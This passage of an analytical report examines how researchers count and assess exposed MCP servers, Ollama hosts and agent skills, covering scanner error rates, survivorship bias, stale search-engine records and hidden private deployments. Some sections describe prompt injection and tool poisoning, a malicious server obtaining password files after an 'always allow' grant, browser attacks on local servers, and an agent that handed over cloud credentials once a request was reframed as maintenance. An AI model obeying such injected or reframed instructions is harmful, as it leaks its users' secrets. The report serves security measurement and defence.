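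Zha and colleagues did a similar check by trying to reproduce 150 of their scanner's 27,123 reports. They succeeded with 124, a precision of 83%. If the sample was representative, about 22,400 of the reports are real.

### Scanners of agent skills

Skills are harder to judge than servers because they consist mainly of written instructions. ClawHub is the public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026. The registry shows results from several automated scanners next to each skill, and researchers have compared these results.

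The scanners seldom agree on which skills to flag. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills (53%), and all three flagged 468 (0.7%). Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. The share of skills reported as risky could therefore be 53% or 0.7%, depending on whether one scanner's flag is enough or all three must agree.

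The pattern is similar on another marketplace, Skills.sh. *Context Matters* (2026) covers 27,111 of its skills, all analysed by the same five scanners. Two or more scanners flagged 8.7%, three or more flagged 2.7%, and all five flagged 33 skills, or 0.12%.

Scanners may disagree because they are looking for different things, so disagreement alone does not show which one is wrong. *ClawHub Security Signals* gives some evidence of this. VirusTotal, which combines the results of many antivirus programs, flagged 72.8% of the skills that the registry had judged malicious. SkillSpector, which uses a language model, flagged only 6.8% of those skills but 75.3% of the ones that the registry had judged suspicious.

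To measure a scanner's errors, someone must independently judge which skills deserve a flag. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, had two people with security experience label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settle their disagreements by discussion. A skill was flagged if it raised a definite concern that called for human review, which is a lower bar than malice. The labellers flagged 69 skills. The table compares three scanners' results with these judgements.

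| Scanner | Skills needing review that it flagged | Acceptable skills that it flagged by mistake | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on a language model | 61% | 19% | 67% |
| Static analysis of the files | 22% | 5% | 75% |
| VirusTotal | 25% | 15% | 51% |

The scanner that caught the most problems also raised the most false alarms, and the most cautious one missed nearly four in five problems. Even the most precise scanner was wrong in one flag out of four. The language-model scanner marked 22,862 skills in the registry as suspicious and only one as malicious, so its flags cannot support a claim that the registry is full of malware.

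For VirusTotal, putting these error rates into the correction formula gives a negative estimate of the share of skills in the whole registry that need review. VirusTotal flagged under 8% of the skills it covered, but its false-alarm rate in the trial was 15%. At that rate, it would flag 15% of skills even if none deserved a flag.

The result is absurd because the formula requires error rates from a sample that resembles the population, and the trial sample differed too much from it. Xiong and Zhang could use only skills whose latest version exactly matched an archive from March 2026, which left 276 to draw from. Their published rates imply that VirusTotal flagged about 19% of those skills, more than twice its rate in the registry. Xiong and Zhang say that their estimates describe only the 276 skills.

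Combining scanners does not remove the problem. *Skill or Threat?* (2026) notes that scanners with similar methods can share blind spots, so their agreement that a skill is safe may not be independent evidence. In Xiong and Zhang's trial, the human reviewers would have flagged 24% of the skills that all three scanners passed.

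## Short-lived deployments and survivorship

Even with a complete candidate list and perfect tests, a scan would describe only the deployments running at the time of the scan. If a developer starts a server on Monday and shuts it down on Tuesday, a scan on Wednesday misses it, whereas a scan on any day of the year finds a server that runs all year.

### Why a snapshot favours long-lived servers

The chance that a scan on a random day catches a server grows in proportion to how long the server runs. Statisticians call the result length-biased sampling. When servers start at a steady rate, a simple rule gives the number present at any moment:

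expected number present = servers started per day × average lifetime in days

Suppose developers start 100 test servers every day and shut each one down after a day. They also start one server every day and keep it running for 100 days.

| | Test servers | Lasting servers |
|---|---|---|
| Started per day | 100 | 1 |
| Lifetime | 1 day | 100 days |
| Present in a snapshot | 100 | 100 |
| Share of all servers started | 99% | 1% |
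| Share of the snapshot | 50% | 50% |

The average server in the snapshot runs for about 50 days in total, while the average server that developers start runs for about two.

If 80% of the test servers and 20% of the lasting ones have no login, the snapshot contains 100 servers without a login out of 200, or 50%, but 79% of all the servers started had none. The 50% is the better guide to current exposure, because an attacker who searched today would find half of the servers open. The 79% measures how often developers set up a server without a login, which matters more to whoever chooses the software's default settings.

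The gap between the two depends on how closely the flaw goes together with lifetime:

snapshot share − share of all servers started = covariance of flaw and lifetime ÷ average lifetime

The covariance is negative when flawed servers tend to have shorter lives than sound ones. The snapshot then looks safer than the full set of servers people started, as in the example. If flawed servers last longer, perhaps because their owners have forgotten them and no longer install updates, the covariance is positive and the snapshot looks less safe than the full set.

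The rule for the number present assumes a steady state, and AI components are still far from one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, drew a random panel of 1,000 remote servers from the official MCP Registry on 24 October 2026. Of the 991 entries whose history they could retrieve, 581 had first appeared after late August. A snapshot of such a young population contains more newcomers than the rule predicts, which weakens the bias towards long-lived servers. It also provides little information about lifetimes, because a new server that will run for years looks the same as one that its owner will delete tomorrow.

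### Counting every host ever seen

Researchers who scan repeatedly and count every host they have found make the opposite error. In the invented example, a daily scan over 100 days would record 10,000 test servers and 200 lasting ones. The total of 10,200 is 51 times the number running on any one day, and only 2% of those servers are lasting ones.

The largest published count of Ollama hosts is a total of this kind. SentinelOne and Censys recorded 175,108 hosts in 7.23 million observations over 293 days. The middle row of the table is calculated by subtraction from their published figures.

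| Times seen | Share of hosts | Approximate number of hosts | Share of observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 36% | 63,000 | under 1% |
| 2 to 100 | 51% | 89,000 | about 23% |
| More than 100 | 13% | 23,000 | nearly 76% |

The observations average about 24,700 a day. If the scanners recorded each host no more than once a day, roughly that many hosts were up on an average day, or one-seventh of the headline figure of 175,108. This is close to the 21,100 hosts that Censys counted on a single day in September 2025. The headline figure is therefore the number of addresses where Ollama answered at some point in almost ten months, not the number exposed at one time.

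In percentages of such a total, a host seen once counts as much as one that answered for months. SentinelOne writes that the "persistent backbone is configured for action" and supports this by reporting that over 48% of hosts advertise tool-calling, the ability to pass instructions to other software. But the 48% covers all the hosts, including the 63,000 seen once, so the share among the 23,000 persistent hosts could be higher or lower.

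The study handles model popularity better, ranking model families by number of hosts, by observations and by host-days (the sum of the days on which each host answered). Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three each time. Other researchers could easily repeat this check. If a result barely changes between weightings, differences in lifetime are probably not distorting it.

### One machine, many addresses

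Internet providers often change a home customer's IP address periodically. If the address changed weekly, a home computer that ran Ollama for all 293 days would appear in the data as 42 hosts that each lasted about a week. A cloud server with a fixed address would appear as one host. If there were equal numbers of both, home computers would make up 98% of the hosts.

This makes the location figures in the Ollama study hard to interpret. By one classification, 56% of the hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home internet providers. By another, telecom and residential networks held 32%, the same share as the largest cloud companies. SentinelOne notes that the host counts look residential, while the always-on machines behave more like cloud services. Home computers would produce that pattern if their addresses changed, but also if their owners switched them off at night.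 Some of the 63,000 hosts seen once were surely brief experiments, and others were probably computers that the scans found again at a new address.

A list of reachable addresses can go out of date quickly. In *Towards Better Internet Citizenship*, Klick, Lau and colleagues (2016) listed every address that answered a September 2015 scan, then measured what share of the hosts in later monthly scans were on that list. After one month, the list covered about 80% of web and file-transfer servers. After six months, it covered 71% of servers using HTTP, but only 43% of the home devices that internet providers manage remotely, mostly routers. Few households replace a router every few months, so Klick and colleagues attributed the difference to changing addresses.

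A list of the network blocks (ranges of neighbouring addresses) that contained at least one host in the first scan lost only about 0.3% of hosts a month. This would be expected if most devices move to another address in the same block, but new customers replacing old ones would produce the same result.

A one-day count largely avoids the problem because few machines change address within a day, but decoys can still distort it. Censys excluded about half of its hosts as suspected decoys because they had more than 45 services, while SentinelOne describes no such filter. Decoys are useful only while they run, so many probably belong to the persistent group. If all of the roughly 10,500 suspected decoys were in that group, they would make up 46% of it, and the conclusion that persistent hosts carry most of the security risk would apply to about half as many machines.

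### Do the riskiest servers last longest?

Padilla scanned for MCP servers four times in July 2026 and compared the last two scans. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were missing on 24 July. Nine of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical were missing (22%), compared with 184 of the other 423 (43%). Padilla infers that the most dangerous deployments are also the most persistent, probably because they support agents in near-production use.

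If this is right, snapshots overstate the share of critical servers among all the servers developers start, but attackers also have more time to find the critical ones. If rating and survival were unrelated, about 17 of the 41 critical servers should have disappeared, and a gap as wide as the one observed would arise by chance about once in 100 trials.

That calculation assumes that servers disappear independently, but many of them share a hosting platform. Suppose one platform was down on 24 July, or had begun to block the scanner, and this accounted for 100 of the missing servers without a critical rating. Excluding those 100, 84 of the remaining 323 would be missing, or 26%, which is close to 22%.

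Shared infrastructure can make an estimate much less precise. Wang and colleagues found that 27 of 422 servers had added support for the newest version of MCP within a month, and 16 of the 27 were under a single domain. Treating every server as independent gave a 95% confidence interval of 4.4% to 9.1% for the share that changed. Accounting for shared domains widened it to 1.6% to 16.4%.

Padilla's totals also suggest that the scanner often failed to find the same server twice. The four runs found 640 different servers in total and the last two found 489, so 151 servers from the first two runs were missing from the last two. The first two runs confirmed 72 and 140 servers, or at most 212 different ones, so at most 61 were found again. At least 79 of the 140 servers in the second run (56%) were therefore missing from the third, although the third run found more than three times as many servers.

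Missing servers at random would not explain why the critical ones survived better, because it would affect both groups equally. The explanation has to be something that differs between them. There are at least three candidates besides the one that Padilla suggests:

- A scanner can recognise a dangerous tool only if the server answers well enough to list it, and a server that answers reliably once is more likely to answer again.
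- Some of the critical servers may be decoys, whose owners tend to keep them running.
- Some platforms create a new web address for every trial version of a project, so a server can seem to vanish while the same code runs elsewhere. This may be less common among servers that let callers run commands.

Padilla is inconsistent about the nine critical servers that disappeared. Early in the paper, Padilla says that their owners fixed them or took them down, but later rightly says that disappearance alone cannot confirm a fix.

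### A month later, on a fixed list

By contrast, Wang and colleagues probed the same 1,000 registry entries on 24 October and 24 November 2026 and recorded an outcome for every one. Of the 960 that gave some response in October, 85 (9%) were unreachable a month later.

A stricter measure is closer to Padilla's. In October, 626 servers answered an MCP request without asking for credentials, and 86 of them (14%) no longer did so in November. The reasons varied:

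| What the 86 servers did in November | Number |
|---|---|
| Could not be reached, or returned a server error | 68 |
| Refused the caller or asked for a login | 8 |
| Gave some other response | 10 |

Padilla's scanner would have counted all 86 as gone, including the eight whose owners may have improved their security. Conversely, six of the 40 entries that were unreachable in October were reachable in November.

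Developers submit entries to the official registry on purpose, whereas Padilla also collected trial versions and hobby projects from hosting platforms. Because the populations differ, a loss of 14% in a month does not disprove a loss of 42% in three days, but it is good evidence that the higher rate does not apply to remote MCP servers in general.

Extending a short-term disappearance rate over a longer period is also a mistake. If 41.6% of servers disappeared every three days, only about two of the 464 would be left after 30 days. In the invented example, half of the 200 servers in a snapshot are gone the next day, but 93 are still running a week later, because the short-lived ones disappear first and most of the rest keep running.

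Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, measured this error for changes to entries in the official registry. On a typical day, about 1.5% of entries changed. Compounding that rate gives an estimate of 36% changing within 30 days, but only 12% did. Most changes were repeat changes to the same entries, and three-quarters of entries never changed in 89 days.

Testing whether the riskiest servers last longest would require following a fixed list of servers for several weeks, retrying each unresponsive server from a second network, and comparing critical servers with others on the same hosting platform. Padilla's single pair of scans justifies such a test but is not enough to support a conclusion.

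### Out-of-date records in search engines

Search engines go on listing a service for some time after they last saw it. According to Shodan's *Data Timeframes*, its website shows the latest record for each address and port from the past 30 days, and Shodan crawls the internet at least once a week. Keeping old records changes the arithmetic:

records listed = servers recorded per day × (average lifetime + time the engine keeps a dead record)

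In the invented example, an engine that caught every server and kept its record for 30 days would list 3,100 test servers and 130 long-lived ones, although only 100 of each were running. An engine that visited each address once a week would catch about one test server in seven, but would list more than 400 of them, nearly all no longer running. A count taken from an engine's index can therefore over-represent short-lived servers, whereas a live scan over-represents long-lived ones.

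Durumeric and colleagues measured how many records in five engines were out of date, using the same 10,000 random addresses as in their coverage comparison.

| Engine | Services listed | Records still live | Live services, without duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 794 million | 92% | 730 million |
| Shodan | 810 million | 68% | 550 million |
| Netlas | 877 million | 49% | 270 million |
| FOFA | 3.1 billion | 20% | 403 million |
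| ZoomEye | 3.5 billion | 10% | 346 million |

Censys, the engine with the smallest advertised total, had the most live services. The researchers work for Censys, so the result needs some scrutiny. They ran the checks from a network separate from the one Censys scans from. They also found that the engines ranked in the same order by the age of their records as by accuracy, and the age of a record does not depend on how well Censys's own test software works. Censys's *The Importance of Poppin’ Fresh Data* reports that Censys had rescanned all of its records within the previous two days, compared with 25% for Shodan and 0.7% for ZoomEye. Some ZoomEye records were more than three years old.

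Huang and colleagues at Delft University of Technology provide a partly independent check on Shodan. Before each round of their vulnerability tests, they checked which of the 104,930 combinations of address and port from Shodan still answered. On average, 73% did, which is close to the 68% that Censys's staff found, though the comparison is rough. The Shodan records were up to six weeks old, which lowers the 73% figure, but some ports that still accepted connections may have belonged to a different service by then, which would raise it.

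A machine that does not respond may still be online. Williams, Edwards and Gardiner (2024), in *Time-to-Lie*, ran two basic network tests on 8,410 devices that Shodan listed, most of them apparently Siemens industrial controllers. They got no usable result for 3,269 (39%) and could not tell whether those devices were offline or set not to answer such tests.

An engine's accuracy for a particular type of software can also differ greatly from its average. Censys listed 30,000 devices with a debugging protocol called WDBRPC, and Durumeric and colleagues could confirm about 16,000. For Digi devices, they confirmed 7,500 of 21,000. They note that many industrial systems connect through mobile networks, where addresses change often. The accuracy of records for MCP servers or Ollama could also be well above or below the average.

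The quality of an engine's data can also change over the years. In 2016, Klick and colleagues noticed that Censys's early snapshots of remote-login servers and some industrial systems probably contained results from previous scans. They reported this to Censys's main contributor, who acknowledged the problem.

Some of the 20,742 candidates that Zhou and colleagues discarded after probing must have been out-of-date records. Counts taken directly from a search engine's results have not been checked by probing. If 68% of Shodan's records for Ollama were live, 17,000 of the 25,000 hosts it lists would be running.

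Old records can distort other measurements too. A server whose owner added a login last week may still appear open. Exposures also seem to last longer than they do, and Durumeric and colleagues warn that this makes security teams look slower at fixing problems. But removing records quickly makes brief outages look like churn, because a service disappears from the records and then returns.

### Abandoned and deleted entries in catalogues

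A catalogue entry can outlive the software it describes. Bharti rebuilt the history of the official MCP Registry from 120 saved copies made between 30 April and 28 July 2026. In that time the registry grew from 3,510 active entries to 18,966. Of the 19,099 names that appeared at some point, only 133 (0.7%) were no longer active at the end. The servers are less durable than their entries. In the panel that Wang and colleagues followed, 9% of the responding servers became unreachable in a single month.

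Measurements of dead or unusable entries vary widely:

| Source | What the researchers checked | Dead, unusable or unreachable |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, October 2026 | 1,000 remote servers in the official registry | 4% |
| Wang and colleagues, November 2026 | the same 1,000 | 12% |
| Sohail, 2026 | 29 remote servers in the official registry | 31% |
| Sohail, 2026 | 150 servers on Smithery | 63% |
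| *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, 2025 | 17,630 entries from several marketplaces | 51% |

The variation comes partly from differing definitions. Wang and colleagues counted a server as unreachable only if it failed to connect, timed out or returned a server error. Sohail also excluded servers that returned certain other errors, such as "page not found". Two-thirds of the Smithery sample came from Smithery's 250 most popular servers. If popular servers are better maintained, the share of dead servers across all of Smithery is probably higher than 63%.

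*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) has the widest scope. It classified 8,656 of 17,630 entries as valid and the rest as abandoned, placeholder or otherwise unusable. In the MCP Market marketplace, only 26% of 14,280 entries passed. These numbers are difficult to reconcile, because they imply 4,891 valid entries outside MCP Market, where there were only 3,350 entries in total. "About half" is therefore a safer estimate of the overall valid share than the exact percentage.

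Abandoned entries tend to make a catalogue look less safe than the software people use. Suppose half of the entries are abandoned, and 60% of the abandoned entries have a known flaw, compared with 20% of the maintained ones. A scan of the code would find flaws in 40% of all entries, but the rate would be 20% for someone who installs only maintained servers.

Malicious entries have the opposite effect, because a registry deletes them when someone reports them. Suppose developers upload 50,000 agent skills in a year, 1,000 of them are malicious, and the registry removes each malicious one after five days on average. By the rule for the number present, a scan at the end of the year would find about 14 malicious skills, or 0.03% of what remains, although 2% of the uploads were malicious. The 0.03% is the risk that a user who installs a random skill that day gets a malicious one. It greatly understates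 how often attackers uploaded malicious skills, and it leaves out everybody who installed one before its removal.

Samples drawn from archives can also miss deleted skills. Xiong and Zhang's ClawHub sample had to match an archive from March 2026, so it excluded skills that the registry had deleted by then and skills that their developers had updated since.

Scans can also miss old versions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents cope when tools change, traced the publication history of 515 MCP servers and found 9,273 versions, an average of 18 per server. A scan of only the latest versions would cover under 6% of those releases. It would miss any flaw that developers had fixed in the newest release, even if most users still ran an older one.

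A server's publication date in the official registry is a poor guide to its age, because the registry resets the date with every new version. Bharti first calculated lifetimes from these dates and got a plausible but wrong answer. All 225 servers that changed version between two copies of the registry also had a new date, so an old server that had just been updated looked new.

Dated copies of the whole catalogue solve much of the survivorship problem. Bharti's system checked the registry every four hours and saved a copy when something had changed, so it would still miss an entry that appeared and vanished between two checks. To count malicious uploads, a researcher would also need the registry's reason for each removal, because an entry disappears from the list whether a developer withdraws an old project or the registry deletes malware.

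## Deployments that no outside scan can see

Repeated scans and extra vantage points cannot find a server that accepts connections only from the computer or company network it runs on. People seem to use MCP at work mainly with such servers. *Building MCP servers in the real world* (Orosz and Nilsson, 2025) draws on accounts from 46 engineers and an interview with Jeremiah Lowin, who created FastMCP, a popular toolkit for building MCP servers. Lowin had expected every company to launch a server for its customers, but found that "Many companies are launching MCP servers, but not publicly." Lowin estimates that perhaps ten public servers get heavy use and that many others have almost no users.

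Lowin runs Prefect, a software company that now talks almost entirely to internal teams, so this may exaggerate the contrast. If it is roughly right, a public scan mostly covers servers that hardly anyone uses.

### What an outside probe tests

Public scans imitate the attacker described in Padilla's study, a stranger on the internet who can send any request to a public address but has no login and has not seen the server's code. Private deployments seldom face this attacker directly. The danger to them usually comes from something the agent reads or the user installs.

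An attacker can hide instructions for the model in an email, a support ticket or a shared document, then wait for an agent to read it (prompt injection). A malicious tool's description can also contain such instructions, which the model reads before it chooses a tool (tool poisoning). The damage a misled agent can do depends on its credentials, which often give it more access than its task requires.

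| Where the component runs | What an outside probe usually gets | Who could test it |
|---|---|---|
| On the user's own computer | Nothing | The user, or security software on the device |
| On a company network | Nothing | The company, or a tester whom it lets in |
| Inside a commercial service | The provider's login page | The provider, or a customer for its own set-up |
| Behind a login | A refusal, or a list of tools it cannot use | Anyone with an account, within the provider's terms |

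### Servers on the user's own computer

A local server runs with the permissions of the person who started it, so it can normally read that person's files and stored passwords. Installing one often takes a single pasted command. Pluto Security notes that the installation feels like enabling a plugin, even though the user is running someone else's code.

Approval prompts do not always stop a malicious server. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a test by the security company OX on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running an older model. OX's malicious server asked to read a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested a type of file that stores passwords and got it with no further prompt. Anthropic replied that this is the documented behaviour once a user grants that permission. A network scan could not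 have found the problem, because it depends on what the user clicked.

A configuration can also become unsafe after the user sets it up. OX looked up 5,095 hostnames from three MCP registries and found that over 2% no longer led to a server. Some of those names were for sale, so an attacker could buy one and offer poisoned tools to every AI application still set to connect to it. A network scanner would record such a hostname only as dead.

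Some local servers do open a network port that nearby computers can reach. Muncaster reports that in June 2025 Backslash Security examined about 7,000 MCP servers and found hundreds open to anyone on the same local network. Pluto Security found the same weakness in mcp-atlassian, a server with more than four million downloads that connects agents to the work-tracking and document tools Jira and Confluence. In HTTP mode, it accepted connections from every network the computer had joined and required no login. A stranger on the same airport Wi-Fi as an employee running the server could use it with the employee's account, but a scanner elsewhere on the internet would normally get no reply because the Wi-Fi router would not forward its probe.

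Attackers can get around the router by using the victim's browser. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026) covers a conference talk in which the security researcher Jonathan Leitschuh showed how a malicious web page can make a visitor's browser send commands to an MCP server on the visitor's machine. The attack worked against MCP's official testing tool and against software from Google, Docker and Amazon. A server can defend against this by checking which website a request comes from, and a catalogue scan could look for that check in published code.

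### Servers on company networks

David Soria Parra, who co-created MCP at Anthropic, told the same conference that companies connect it every day to customer records, Jira tickets, internal wikis and data warehouses. At Anthropic, the most-used internal servers connect to the company's knowledge base and Slack.

The main weakness on these networks is likely to be broad credentials. A developer often gives the server one powerful account on the system it connects to, and the server uses that account for every caller. A junior employee's agent could then read records that the employee is not allowed to open, and the logs would show only the server's account. A firewall does not prevent this, because the caller is already inside the network.

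Malicious instructions can also cross the firewall in ordinary messages. An outsider who cannot connect to the internal server can still submit a support ticket that an agent will read. A probe cannot test for this even if it reaches the server, because the weakness depends on the combination of the model, the documents it reads and the tools it can use.

Some companies guard their internal servers carefully. According to Cloudflare's *Scaling MCP adoption* (2026), its employees need approval for a new server, build it from a template that blocks changes to data by default, and must log in to use servers that reach private systems. Cloudflare regards local servers as a security liability. It looks for unapproved remote servers by inspecting employees' outgoing web traffic for characteristic MCP messages, which only someone inside the network can do. Cloudflare sells the products involved,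 so the post is partly an advertisement, and a company with its own security platform is hardly typical.

### Agents inside commercial services

A company can also use agents without running any agent software itself, by switching them on in a service it already pays for. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, offers agents under the name Agentforce. Customers reach the service through the provider's systems, so outsiders have no separate server to find. Each customer's instructions, data and permissions are behind its account login.

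An agent on a hosted service may also read text that strangers wrote, such as a customer's message, and may hold more permissions than it needs. In September 2026 Infosecurity Magazine reported vulnerabilities in Agentforce that an attacker could exploit without the victim clicking anything. A researcher could open an account and test the service's defences, but would not learn how other customers had configured their agents. One flaw in such a service can affect thousands of companies without changing a count of exposed servers.

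Companies may not know about all the AI components they have. Wiz's *State of AI in the Cloud 2026* (2026) found that 63% of organisations had AI models running on their own cloud infrastructure. In 18% of those organisations, all of these models came as part of another company's software.

### Functions behind a login

A network scan counts a server that asks for a login as protected, which is accurate about the login itself but doesn't show what happens after someone logs in. A customer may be able to read another customer's records, or an agent that needs to read one calendar may have permission to edit every calendar in the company.

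Alex Salazar, who runs the agent-tools company Arcade, argued at the MCP conference that a server should check every request against the permissions of both the agent and its user. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's account, most organisations confirm who is calling but do not enforce what the caller may do. The account includes no figures, and Arcade sells a product to address this problem. A probe without credentials cannot test either check, because the server never assigns it an identity. What happens after login on the 4,740 protected servers in Zhou and colleagues' data is therefore as unknown as it is on private servers.

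### What Wiz found in cloud accounts

The best evidence on how many deployments are private comes from Wiz, which sells software that inventories what its customers run on cloud platforms. This lets it see both private and publicly reachable deployments. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* examines how often organisations leave MCP servers reachable from the internet and what those servers expose.

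| Finding | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| MCP is present | 80% | cloud environments |
| At least one MCP server is exposed | about 1 in 6 | cloud environments with MCP |
| Lists all its tools to an anonymous caller | about 70% | exposed servers |
| Returns real data when the caller uses a tool | about 42% | exposed servers |
| Exposes a sensitive system behind it | about 10% | exposed servers |

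Out of 1,000 cloud environments, 800 would contain MCP, and about 133 of those would expose a server. An outside scan would find no MCP server in the other 667, which are five out of six environments with MCP. This understates how much is hidden, because an environment with one exposed server may also have dozens of private ones. The study also leaves out anything that runs on laptops.

The percentages near the top of the table are shares of environments, and those further down are shares of servers, so they cannot simply be multiplied together. If each of the 133 environments had exactly one exposed server, about 13 environments would expose a sensitive system. If each had five, there would be 665 exposed servers, about 67 of which would expose a sensitive system, and those could be spread across as few as 14 environments or as many as 67. Wiz does not publish the number of servers or environments,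 so readers cannot narrow that range.

Wiz does not define "environment". Its annual report uses the word interchangeably with "organisation", giving the same figure, 81%, for the share of each that uses managed AI services. The environments presumably belong to Wiz's customers, companies with enough in the cloud to pay for monitoring. Small firms, hobbyists and companies that keep their systems on their own premises are probably rare in the data. Customers may also be more careful than other companies, or may have bought the product because they had a problem.

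The 80% may include software that nobody uses. Wiz says that MCP "can be found" in these environments, which could mean a running server or only a copy of one in a software package. A program that includes MCP support as a minor feature might also count.

The annual report gives the same 80% but puts the share of environments with MCP that had an internet-facing server at only 5%, a third of the share in the study of exposed servers. Exposure may have risen between the two publications, or Wiz may have improved its detection. The definitions may also differ, since a cloud setting can allow outside connections without a server answering them. SiliconANGLE (2026) repeated the figure as 5% of environments, but it is 5% of the 80%, or 4% of all environments.

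Wiz found that 70% of exposed servers list their tools, well above the rates of about 40% that Zhou and colleagues and Bloomberry found. Many exposed company servers were probably never meant to be public, so they may be less protected than the average public server. But if Wiz, like Goldberg, counted only servers that completed a handshake, that alone could explain the higher rate.

Wiz also reports that nearly all the servers still use the first version of MCP, which had no login mechanism. That finding is weak if the scanner requested the first version, because MCP requires a server to reply with the requested version if it supports it. Newer servers that still support the first version would then appear to be outdated.

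The 42% and 10% figures are more informative about risk than most results from public scans, because the researchers called tools and examined the responses. A server that answers questions about public documentation would count towards the 42%, and Wiz stresses that many servers allow anonymous access on purpose. The serious cases in the 10% include a server that returned a named person's retirement-account balance and another that gave access to an internal issue tracker containing security cases and passwords. In one test, an agent refused a blunt request for cloud credentials, then handed them over when the researchers described the same action as routine maintenance.

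The researchers did not call any tools that change or delete data, so they could not confirm that those tools work for strangers. They did not publish results for the private servers in the same environments.

### Surveys and internal counts

Surveys also cover private use, but their results depend on what respondents know and how they interpret the questions. *MCP Locked In Its Architecture Today. Now the Hard Part* (Ellison, 2026) describes a July 2026 survey of 100 senior software engineers in the United States and Britain. Stacklok, which sells a platform for managing MCP servers, ran the survey with the Agentic AI Foundation. In the responses, experiments and local development made up 86% of MCP use, production with little oversight 9%, and governed production across the company 5%.

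With 100 respondents, the margin of error on the 86% is about seven percentage points. Ellison also writes that 41% of respondents reported having MCP in production, although the breakdown leaves only 14%. Both can be right if 41% is the share of organisations with any production use and 14% is the share of all use. But 41% is also the total in Stacklok's previous survey, from December 2025, so somebody may have carried it over by mistake.

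The 86% includes both deployments that a scan could see and ones it couldn't, so it isn't the share that a scan would miss. Many experiments are public, like the demonstration servers that Zhou and colleagues found. The production servers might be almost entirely private, in which case a public scan would mostly cover experiments.

Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Software 2026* (2026) reports the December survey, which covered 300 senior leaders at large companies, split equally between software, finance and retail. It asked where the companies' MCP servers were or would be hosted:

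| Hosting | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Entirely on their own premises or in a private cloud | 13% |
| Mostly on their own premises or in a private cloud | 20% |
| An even mix of private cloud and outside providers | 30% |
| Mostly with outside providers | 24% |
| Entirely with outside providers | 12% |

About a third of the companies keep most or all of their MCP servers on private infrastructure, or plan to. Servers hosted by an outside provider are not necessarily public, because the provider may put them behind its own login. In a separate question, 47% said they isolate their MCP servers on the network.

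The respondents were senior decision-makers. Only 11% said they personally build or use MCP servers in production, and 39% had no hands-on experience, so some may have been repeating what their teams had told them. Adoption also varies by industry. Across all 300 respondents, 12% reported broad production use, compared with 3% in Stacklok's *State of Model Context Protocol in Financial Services 2026* (2026).

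A survey by the software company Docker found AI agents in production at 60% of organisations, with most deployments still internal. Docker cautions that its respondents are at the leading edge of adoption.

At the MCP conference, two Uber staff members said the company has more than 1,500 internal agents active each month and over 60,000 agent runs a week, or about 40 per agent. A central gateway automatically turns Uber's more than 10,000 internal services into MCP tools. The company checks third-party MCP servers much more strictly than its own.

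Uber's numbers show how poorly a count of servers can reflect use. If Uber's gateway had a public address, a network scan might count it as one server, the same as a student's test project. We can't tell from these numbers how typical Uber is, since conference organisers invite companies with impressive stories.

### MCP on employees' devices

Security software on employees' computers can record which MCP servers they have set up, including local ones. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8% of the developers had at least one MCP server installed. Pluto Security found a median of 288 distinct servers per organisation and three per device. Among devices with at least one MCP server, 14% had only local ones, 43% only remote ones, and 43% both.

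Pluto does not say how many organisations the median of 288 covers. Its growth figures, which show the number of distinct servers rising by 72% to 98% between May and August 2026, come from four customers. If the median also covers only a few organisations, adding one large customer could change it a lot.

A third figure, from the company Clutch Security, is 3,056 MCP server deployments in an average organisation of 10,000 people. NHI Mgmt Group's *MCP Servers Under the Microscope* reports Clutch's finding that 15.28% of employees run these servers, about two each. The total is less precise than it looks, because it is exactly 1,528 employees multiplied by a rounded average of two. If the true average were 1.6, the total would be about 2,400. The 15.28% is far below Snyk's 50.8%, which makes sense because most employees are not developers and the Clutch figures are from December 2025, half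 a year earlier.

Local servers could easily outnumber public ones. GitHub had nearly 22.8 million active developers at the end of 2025, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). If just 1% of them ran one local server each, there would be about 228,000 local servers, more than ten times the roughly 21,000 that Censys found on the public internet in May 2026. Snyk's and Pluto's figures suggest a share well above 1%, although their customers are probably more interested in AI than the average developer.

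Snyk also reports from the device data that one in seven developers with MCP servers had at least one security finding, and one in twelve had a finding of high or critical severity. It confirmed 392 cases of prompt injection in tool descriptions. The number of affected developers could be much lower, since one developer may have had several cases. Snyk does not say how many servers the descriptions came from.

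These rates are not comparable with those from public scans. The one-in-seven figure (14%) is a share of developers, each of whom may have several servers, and Snyk tests tool descriptions and configurations more than whether a stranger can connect. Snyk also scanned public catalogues and found at least one flaw in 36.82% of 3,984 agent skills. The 37% and 14% figures cover different components and different units, so they do not show that people install mostly the safer components.

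Private agents often take in text that somebody else wrote. Pluto found that 82% of MCP installations are of servers that normally bring in such text, including search results, emails and support tickets. This exposure makes prompt injection possible, but most of the text is harmless, and a model may ignore malicious instructions.

### Secrets in public and private code

Researchers need to run the same test on private and public systems to learn which are more secure. GitGuardian does this for secrets (the passwords, keys and access tokens that programs use to log in to other services). It sells software that finds secrets in customers' code, and it also searches public code on GitHub.

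| What GitGuardian scanned in 2025 | Share with at least one secret |
|---|---|
| Public code repositories | 5.6% |
| Repositories on companies' own GitLab servers, open on the web by mistake | 12% |
| Images in companies' own Docker registries, open on the web by mistake | 18% |
| Internal code repositories | 32.2% |

The internal rate is nearly six times the public rate. GitGuardian attributes the gap to developers taking less care when they believe outsiders will never see their code. The gap also appeared in its previous report, which found secrets in 35% of private repositories.

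Being private is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because the two groups of repositories have different owners. Many public GitHub repositories are coursework or hobby projects that never connect to anything requiring a password, whereas internal repositories mostly belong to companies with databases and cloud accounts. GitHub also blocks some recognisable secrets before a developer can publish them. If the same company kept one repository public and an identical one private, the ratio would probably be much smaller than six.

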